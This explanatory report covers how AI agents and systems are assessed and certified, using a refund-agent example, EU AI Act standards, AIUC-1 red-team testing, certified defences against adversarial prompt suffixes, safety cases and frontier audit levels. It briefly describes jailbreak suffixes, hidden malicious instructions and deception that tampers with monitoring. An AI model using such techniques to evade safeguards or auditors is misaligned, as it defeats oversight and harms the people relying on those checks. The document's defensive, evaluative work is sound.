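A requirement is useful only if an assessor could find that the agent fails it. "At most 1 wrongful payment in 10,000 requests from ordinary error" qualifies, but "the agent is safe" doesn't. The retailer's two numerical targets are therefore good requirements. Other good requirements, such as keeping a log of every payment or letting each customer appeal to a person, don't specify a rate.

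The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

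The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked in May 2023 for them to be ready by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had finished one, EN 18286, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286 doesn't set a failure rate either. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. So the first presumption of conformity available under the Act's high-risk rules covers how a provider manages quality. The standards for testing a system's accuracy or robustness are still in development.

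A provider can't use ISO/IEC 42001 to fill the gap. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

None of this binds the vendor, because refunding shoes is not a high-risk use. The vendor can choose a voluntary scheme such as AIUC-1, or agree its own standard with the retailer. An agreed standard would match the retailer's needs better, but other customers might not recognise the result.

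### What the tests in an agent scheme show

AIUC-1 requires evidence about both the company and the agent. Its more than 50 controls cover six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. According to Sensiba, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the risks include leaked data, unsafe use of tools and hidden malicious instructions. These are close to what the retailer fears from fraudsters.

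ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Divided evenly, that is about 417 tests per category, which supports a weaker claim about failure rates than 5,835 tests of one kind would. If an agent passed all 417 and the tests were independent, its failure rate on that kind of test could still be as high as 0.7%, by the 3/n formula used for the refund audit.

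The retailer also cannot multiply that 0.7% by 200,000 requests, because the testers choose difficult prompts rather than a random sample of what customers send. The tests are good evidence that the vendor has dealt with known attacks, but the vendor still needs its audit of randomly chosen requests to assess ordinary errors.

Fin says the whole certification typically takes four to ten weeks. The refund agent needs about eight weeks just to receive 30,000 requests, so a vendor with a new agent could be certified before it had enough live data to check the error target.

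### Mathematical certificates

Computer scientists also use "certificate" for a mathematical guarantee about a model's behaviour. One influential method, randomised smoothing, protects image classifiers against small malicious changes to a picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how much protection it gives.

The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, asks the classifier to label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability at least p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the answer, where

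R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If nothing is known about the other labels, p_B is set to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 9,060 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The analyst can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64. An attacker could change 10,000 colour values by 0.0064 each, which is less than two of the 255 steps on a normal brightness scale, and the answer would still be "cat".

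The probability in this calculation is estimated by counting, so the guarantee depends partly on that estimate. It also covers only whether the answer is stable, so if the animal is a dog, the guarantee applies to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For 49% of the pictures, the answer was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change smaller than 0.5.

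Randomised smoothing works on large networks because it needs only their outputs. Some proofs about language models use a similar idea. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues studied attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding a string of nonsense to the end. Their program deletes the last token of the request, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen number, and runs a safety filter on each version. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the added string is no longer than the chosen number of tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so the program blocks the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original.

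This proof holds for a language model of any size, but only against that disguise and up to the chosen length. The filter can still miss a harmful request written in plain words. It also has many more opportunities to flag a harmless one by mistake.

The vendor can't prove in the same way that its agent never makes a wrongful payment. Whether a payment is wrongful depends on what a receipt shows and what the retailer meant by its policy, and nobody has written either down as mathematics. But the vendor could prove, for example, that the ordinary software that sends the money never pays more than $500 on a request or pays twice for the same order, whatever the language model outputs. The proof would help only if every payment went through that software.

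### Joining the evidence to the claim

By now the vendor might have an audit, a set of attack tests and a proof about the payment limit. A safety case, like the one Waymo makes before a release, is the argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. Companies in several British industries write them too. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out a version for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a limit, for example 0.1%. It does so in six steps:

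1. Describe the whole system and where it will operate.
2. List the specific outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as who can get at the model's weights.
4. Divide the system into parts that someone can analyse.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

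The developer draws the result as a diagram of claims and sub-claims, and can also give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that a system is unable to do the harm, that controls around it would prevent the harm, that it can be trusted to behave well, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. They expect developers to rely on inability first and to move down the list as models become more capable. A developer can't argue inability for the refund agent, since it can obviously pay people. The payment limit supports an argument from control, and the audit supports one from trustworthiness.

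Suppose the vendor's main claim is that version 3.1 makes at most 20 ordinary errors a year for this retailer. An audit that found no errors in 30,000 requests isn't enough to establish this. The vendor also has to support each assumption behind the count, such as that the checker notices every wrongful payment, and the claim that the retailer is running the version the vendor tested. The argument fails if any of these sub-claims is false.

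Confidence falls quickly as such claims accumulate. If an argument needs ten claims, each has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the argument's ten claims were independent, the vendor would need about 99.5% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole argument. Claims are seldom fully independent. If the vendor were 95% confident in each claim, its confidence in the whole argument would be 95% if the claims all depended on the same fact and were true or false together, and 50% if no two could be false at once. An assessor who doesn't know how the claims are related can say only that it is between 50% and 95%.

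A 40% chance that the argument fails means that 40% of arguments of this quality would leave open whether the agent meets its target. It doesn't mean a 40% chance that the agent misses its target, because the agent might be excellent even if the vendor tested it on the wrong requests.

A second line of argument can restore much of the confidence. Suppose an audit of live payments provides another argument for the same claim, with an 80% chance of being sound. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. But if both audits used the same checker, and it can't recognise a forged receipt, that flaw would undermine both arguments.

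The vendor also writes its own safety case, and it has a strong incentive to leave out unfavorable facts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators also review a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. The retailer's fraud team would be a natural choice to write one for the refund agent.

### Who does the assessing

Under the EU AI Act, the provider usually assesses its own system. For systems covered by points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", a procedure that involves no notified body (clause reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments under EU law.

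Point 1 covers biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out two assessment routes for these systems, internal control or review by a notified body, which examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Most standards are unfinished, so a provider seeking an assessment today would probably have to go to a notified body. The duties don't begin until December 2027, so this may change by then.

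According to Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, after the assessment the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, enters the system in an EU database where the Act requires it, and attaches the CE marking. For a CV-sorting tool, the provider can do all of this without outside approval. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the result is a declaration, not a certification. A company that buys the tool should read the CE marking as the provider's own legal statement, for which the authorities can hold the provider responsible.

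AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarifies that a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself require the product to be assessed by a notified body. If the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

Under certain conditions, the amendment also lets notified bodies that already assess such products assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for these products begin. After that, a body will need approval under the AI Act itself to do this work. If an AI system that the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission will be responsible for that assessment.

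Outside assessors have interests too. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps a vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification close gaps in its practices and technical set-up. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an auditor such as Schellman judges whether the vendor conforms to the standard. AIUC also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificate and sells insurance for the certified agents. ElevenLabs, for instance, got insurance for its voice agents through AIUC-1.

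Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The reply is partly convincing, and few certifiers have money at stake in this way. But it applies only to harms that the policy covers, and every certificate also brings in a potential insurance customer. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

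### Grading audits by depth

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit of a leading AI developer could have found. Their cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Approximate cost |
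|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
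| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and facilities as well, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

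At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They typically report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which would catch a vendor that submits version 3.1 and sells version 3.2.

A higher level means more confidence in the finding, whatever the finding is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so the level is not a safety rating.

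Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including AIUC, and could gain from more demand for audits. But the proposal would also restrict these organisations. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, payment could not depend on the result, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also want the field to find a way to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

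An audit at these prices makes no sense for the refund agent, since the retailer's total allowance for wrongful payments is $20,000 a year. Smaller schemes could still adopt the practice of stating what an audit could not have detected.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Six companies will soon have to decide how deep their audits should go. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

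- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It initially gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

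Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards that the auditor would assess it against. This could be useful if the auditor exposes weak standards early. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own work.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which could be a much larger task. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord leaves open who may do the audits, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells such audits and would benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but her point is right. A company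 could keep the promise either by hiring a firm for three weeks of outside testing or by opening its records for a year.

Readers of the first audit reports could use the AALs to tell these cases apart, by checking how long the auditor worked, what it could see and what it accepted without verifying. Without that information, readers can learn little about risk from a statement like "an external auditor found our controls effective".

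### Issuing, monitoring and withdrawing

The statement should let a reader unfamiliar with the assessment work out what the assessor found, because the schemes above differ so much that the word "certified" is of little help.

| Certificate or mark | Object | Who assesses | What a buyer learns about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE marking, most Annex III uses | A high-risk AI system | The provider | The provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements; any accuracy figures are in the instructions for use |
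| CE marking with a notified body | A high-risk AI system | An approved outside body | The same, with an outside check of documents and quality management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | A certification body | Nothing directly |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | AIUC and an accredited auditor | The agent went through a set of hostile tests |
| Randomised smoothing | One answer to one input | Anyone who repeats the calculation | Small changes to the input won't alter the answer |

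An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects the annual audit. A three-month interval is short for a certification, but a vendor that updates its agent monthly would release about three versions between tests.

Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The vendor of the refund agent could copy this rule by agreeing in advance that a new language model or a higher payment limit needs a new assessment, but new wording in the agent's emails doesn't.

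Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate automatically loses its status when one of its assumptions no longer holds. This requires writing the assumptions down and monitoring them with software. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. Clymer and colleagues likewise want auditors to keep investigating after approval, and to revoke a certification if new evidence undermines the safety case.

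With an estimate, Body B can set such a trigger in advance. Suppose the retailer audits 2,500 random payments a month and the agent pays half of all requests. If the agent exactly meets its target for ordinary errors, one payment in 5,000 is wrongful, so the audit finds an average of 0.5 a month and finds three or more by chance in about one month in 70. If the agent's error rate were ten times higher, the audit would find three or more in about seven months out of eight. Body B could therefore suspend the certificate whenever a monthly audit finds three or more wrongful payments, and would seldom suspend it while the agent meets its target.

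### Whether to certify now

The best reason to certify agents now is that companies are already buying them, and most buyers would otherwise have only the vendor's word. Even an imperfect scheme makes a vendor name a specific version, open its logs to someone else and fix the problems that tests reveal. Schemes also improve as people gain experience using them, which can't happen if everyone waits for finished standards. AIUC and the accountants' association AICPA now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established type of audit report on a company's controls, so auditors with long experience of evidence and independence can work with people who know how to attack an agent.

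The requirements, however, are immature. European experts have worked on harmonised standards for more than three years and finished one. AIUC-1 doesn't define the thing it certifies, and the White House accord doesn't define an auditor. A certificate based on weak requirements can do harm if it leads a buyer to relax its own checks, and certificates have misled buyers before. Early requirements can also become hard to change once many companies have paid to meet them. Small developers may be unable to afford certification, a risk that Desai raises even though her firm sells certification.

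Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different certificates. An assessor can already certify that a payment limit works or that a given version made no errors in 30,000 randomly chosen requests, because these claims are exact and anyone can repeat the check. A certificate that an agent is "safe", or that a frontier model won't contribute to a catastrophe, would need requirements that nobody has yet written convincingly. Narrow, short-lived certificates therefore seem worth issuing now, provided the seller doesn't advertise them as broad ones.

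### Minimum evidence for the refund agent

For a narrow certificate covering ordinary errors, fraud and payment limits, body B should ask the vendor and the retailer for at least the following:

- **The object.** Version numbers or dates for the agent, its language model, instructions, tools and filters, and for the retailer's refund policy. The certificate should also state the countries, languages and yearly volume it covers.
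- **The requirements.** At most 1 ordinary error in 10,000 requests, at most 20 fraudulent payments a year, $500 per request and a cap on total daily payouts, with written rules for doubtful cases.
- **Ordinary errors.** About 32,000 recent requests, chosen at random, without a wrongful payment. This is slightly more than 30,000 because a checker that recognised all 50 planted errors might still miss 6% of real ones.
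- **Fraud.** At least 120 independent attacks by skilled testers, none successful. This would show a success rate below 2.5%, which keeps losses within the target at 800 attempts a year, the top of the specialists' range. It covers only tricks like those the testers tried, so the certificate should say so.
- **Hard limits.** A proof, or an exhaustive test, that the payment software enforces both caps whatever the language model requests, and evidence that the agent has no other way to pay.
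- **The argument.** A short safety case that lists every assumption, with a reply from the retailer's fraud team.
- **The assessor.** A named body that didn't help to build the agent or its controls, whose fee doesn't depend on the result, and which discloses its other business with the vendor.
- **Monitoring.** A monthly audit of 2,500 random payments, a list of changes that require a new assessment, and notice from the model's supplier before it changes the model.
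- **The end.** An expiry date no more than 12 months away, a rule that three wrongful payments in one monthly audit suspend the certificate, and a public page where other retailers can see whether it is still valid.

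## Errors that follow from treating tiers, estimates and certificates as the same

Few companies will collect this much evidence about an agent that issues refunds. Most will have a tier, perhaps an informal estimate, and a certificate for something related, and will be tempted to use whichever they have to answer every question about risk. Some of the resulting mistakes are arithmetical. Others come from misunderstanding what an assessor examined, a kind of mistake that contributed to two plane crashes.

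### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs get the same rating, and for many more the bands are too wide to show which risk is larger.

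Suppose one cell of a risk matrix covers a yearly likelihood of 1% to 10% and a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The expected loss ranges from $10,000 a year (1% × $1 million) to $1 million a year (10% × $10 million), so two hazards with the same rating can have expected losses that differ by a factor of 100.

A matrix can also put a smaller risk above a larger one:

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Likelihood band | Loss | Expected loss |
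|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.9% | 0.1% to 1% | $9 million | $81,000 |
| Outage | 1.1% | 1% to 10% | $1.1 million | $12,100 |

In this invented example, the losses from an outage and a data leak both fall in the $1 million to $10 million band, so the two hazards' ratings differ only because of their likelihood bands. The outage gets the higher rating, although the expected loss from the data leak is almost seven times as large.

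*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill would count as negligible damage, so the first leak would be rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, however, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

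Better-drawn bands can't remove these errors entirely. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so each curve cuts through several cells, and some points in a higher-rated cell will be smaller risks than some points in the lower-rated cell next to it.

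Cox therefore asked what a matrix could still guarantee, and set out three modest conditions. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a hazard straight from the bottom category to the top. As far as the grid allows, equal risks should get equal ratings at the two extremes. For a three-by-three grid with three ratings, only one arrangement meets all three: the left column and bottom row are low, the top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium.

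Even with this grid, someone who sees only the ratings can be sure which of two hazards is riskier only when one is rated high and the other low. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, this is true of about 12% of random pairs. Many companies colour their grids by intuition, so they have less reason to trust the ranking.

The errors are worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, which is normal because people work hardest to prevent the severe ones. For example, say likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 gets a medium rating because its likelihood is high, but its risk is only 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a likelihood of 0.4 gets a low rating because neither value is high, but its risk is 0.14. In this example every medium hazard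 is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager who deals with the medium hazards first always puts smaller risks ahead of larger ones.

Some methods replace the words with numbers. Failure mode and effects analysis, which is common in engineering, multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Krisper objects that multiplying values on an ordinal scale is meaningless, for the same reason that words like "very low" can't go into Anthropic's risk formula. For example, a failure that could kill someone (10) but is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40. A nuisance (3) that is common (5) and harder to detect (4) scores 60, so it gets attention first. If deadly failures were given a severity score of 100 instead, the order would be reversed, even though the failures were the same.

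### Many low risks can outweigh a high one

A company that reviews only its high-tier systems assumes that the low-tier ones don't matter much in total. Tiers can't support that assumption because they can't be added up. An international standard on risk assessment lists this as a limitation of risk matrices, since no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

Suppose a retailer has one high-tier agent with a 10% chance each year of a $1 million failure. It also has 300 low-tier agents, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 failure.

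| | High-tier agent | 300 low-tier agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per agent | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss in total | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 10% | 95%, if failures are independent |

Every agent is in the right tier, yet the low-tier agents cost three times as much on average. If they all run on the same language model, they may also share a flaw. In the extreme case, where all 300 fail together or not at all, the average loss is still $300,000 a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $30 million. The retailer can't find this problem by reviewing the agents one at a time.

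The retailer can get a rough total without examining all 300 agents in depth. It could estimate the losses from a random sample of 20 and list which agents share a model, a payment system or a set of passwords.

### Why people still use matrices

Organisations still use matrices despite Cox's criticism, and there is a reasonable case for them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections transmitted by donated blood. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones (correlation −0.81), which is the pattern that should cause the most trouble for matrices.

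The matrix ranked the infections fairly well, rating two common ones as medium and the rest as low. Both medium infections were larger risks than any of the low ones. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a clear case of a larger risk rated below a smaller one only after adding made-up data points that followed the same general pattern. However, the risks rated low differed by a factor of about 1,000.

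They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. This seems right for choosing what to examine first, when a reviewer mainly needs to separate the extremes. It helps to define the categories so that different people can apply them in the same way, such as "more than once a year" instead of "often". A matrix is much less suitable for dividing a budget, because that requires knowing how much larger one risk is than another.

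Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges. He acknowledges that numerical methods can also leave out important factors, and they take more work. But a company that can place a hazard between 1% and 10% has already made a rough numerical estimate. Keeping that range next to the rating would take almost no extra work, and it would have shown that the data leak and the outage needed a closer look.

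### A severity class that depended on pilots

The severity class of an aircraft failure determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how thoroughly engineers must analyse it. Boeing's 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. Boeing's engineers had to decide how serious it would be if MCAS did this by mistake.

The NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing assumed pilots would quickly notice and correct an unintended nose-down movement caused by MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. The FAA's limit is about one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and one per billion for a catastrophic one, so the assumption about pilots made the limit 10,000 times looser. It also meant that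 Boeing didn't have to apply the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

Boeing checked the assumption in a simulator, but simulated only the unwanted nose-down movement, without the faulty sensor reading that might cause it. A real sensor fault would also set off several warnings at once, so the test pilots had an easier task than airline crews would. Boeing also had some evidence against the assumption. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

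In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died. The NTSB later made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was that safety assessments should consider the combined effect on pilots of all the warnings a failure triggers.

The label "Major" was largely a prediction about people, though it sounded like a finding about the software. Companies make similar predictions when they put an AI system in a lower tier because a human approves its decisions. If the retailer put the refund agent in a lower tier because a clerk approves the larger refunds, it could test whether the clerk's review justifies that tier by adding some wrongful requests to the queue and counting how many the clerk approves. A clerk who approves 500 refunds a day may not catch many of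 the wrongful requests.

A number can rest on the same kind of assumption. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated after the first 737 MAX crash that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Congress then ordered an expert review of how the FAA estimates such risks. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the review panel made 13 recommendations, but that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel. An estimate of 15 fatal crashes should have been alarming enough without a more accurate figure, but the FAA still needed a limit on estimated risk above which it would ground the aircraft.

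### A certified factory with fraudulent implants

The French company PIP sold breast implants with the CE mark. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. More than 300,000 women had received PIP implants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants*.

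The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the breast implant maker PIP. In *PIP breast implants*, TÜV Rheinland writes that it never tested the implants and certified only PIP's quality management system, as EU law required for this type of device. Its auditors examined how PIP said it made the implants, and PIP deceived them. PIP's founder later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, including fraud against TÜV Rheinland.

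Nobody independent had to check regularly what was in the implant, although a patient could reasonably have taken the CE mark to mean that someone had. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, though they did have to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements (discussed in Taylor Wessing, 2017).

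Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* reports that one French court said PIP's orders of approved gel did not match the number of implants it produced from 2002, and that the certifier should have noticed. TÜV Rheinland replied that it had acted diligently and that tracking down fraud was not its role. Courts in Germany and several other countries have dismissed claims against it. French appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021, and France's highest civil court ruled on several of them in 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

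Whoever is legally responsible, two fairly cheap checks could have exposed PIP's fraud. Someone could have bought a few implants and analysed the filling, or compared the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. Neither check relies on the manufacturer's description of its own process.

Buyers of AI systems can make the same mistake with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, not its products. For the refund agent, checking a random sample of live payments is equivalent to analysing an implant, and comparing the agent's logs with the retailer's bank statements is equivalent to comparing gel with implants. If the bank statements show 100,400 refunds and the logs show 100,000, the agent or someone else has made 400 payments that no audit of the logs could find.

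### Recalls of cleared medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have risk classes, official clearance and records of failure, so they show how much these three can differ. The Food and Drug Administration puts each device in one of three risk classes. For most AI devices, the manufacturer then seeks clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This often doesn't require a trial with patients.

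*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on old patient data. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues considered high-risk had a prospective study, which follows what happens when doctors use the device. A higher risk category therefore did not mean that a device had better clinical evidence.

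Recalls provide some information about what happened to devices after authorisation. Lee and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), studied 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) were recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

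It would be wrong to read 6.3% as the chance that a cleared device is unsafe. Some devices had been on sale for years and others for a few months, and a recall can mean either a software update or a withdrawal. Companies also recall a device only if someone notices a fault. A hospital that rarely compares an AI system's diagnoses with patients' later results won't find many errors to report.

The early recalls suggest that clearance left some important faults undiscovered. A hospital that treats clearance as evidence of accuracy may skip the local test that would have found them. Before anyone relies on the device, the hospital could run it on several hundred of its own past cases, or run it alongside its doctors for a month without showing them its output.

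### Certificates without a real audit

TÜV Rheinland did visit PIP's factory, whereas prosecutors in a US case that ended in settlements in 2026 alleged that the certifier barely existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, paid the company AiNET about $10.7 million from 2012 to 2018 for the use of a data centre. According to the Justice Department's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, AiNET's chief executive had created an entity called Uptime Council and drafted letters in its name that certified the data centre as Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability and security.

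The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2026. The chief executive had to pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty (SEC OIG, *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC*, 2026). In August he agreed to pay $1.8 million to resolve a civil case, in which the government alleged that Uptime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site, and that the data centre did not reach the required Tier III (NDTV, *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*). His lawyer disputes the government's presentation of the case (Lanny J. Davis and Associates, *The Justice Department in its press release allowed the SEC to hide*, 2026).

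Tier IV comes with an expected availability of 99.995%, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. The SEC could have compared that figure with its own experience, since it had problems with the site's power, cooling and security during the contract. A customer can also ask a certifier directly who did the inspection and when. Here the certifier was invented, so asking might have raised doubts before the SEC signed anything.

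A second case concerns Delve, a start-up that sells technology companies software for passing security audits and was valued at $300 million. In March 2026 the anonymous author deepdelver, who claims to work for a former customer, alleged in the post *Delve* (2026) that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for security reports before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. The post describes forms that Delve had already filled in, including ten standard risks and the minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve has denied wrongdoing, and the main allegations remain unproven. The start-up programme Y Combinator has dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

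According to the same post, Delve's salespeople told customers that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. If every applicant passes, a pass can't help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one, though a buyer might find the record reassuring.

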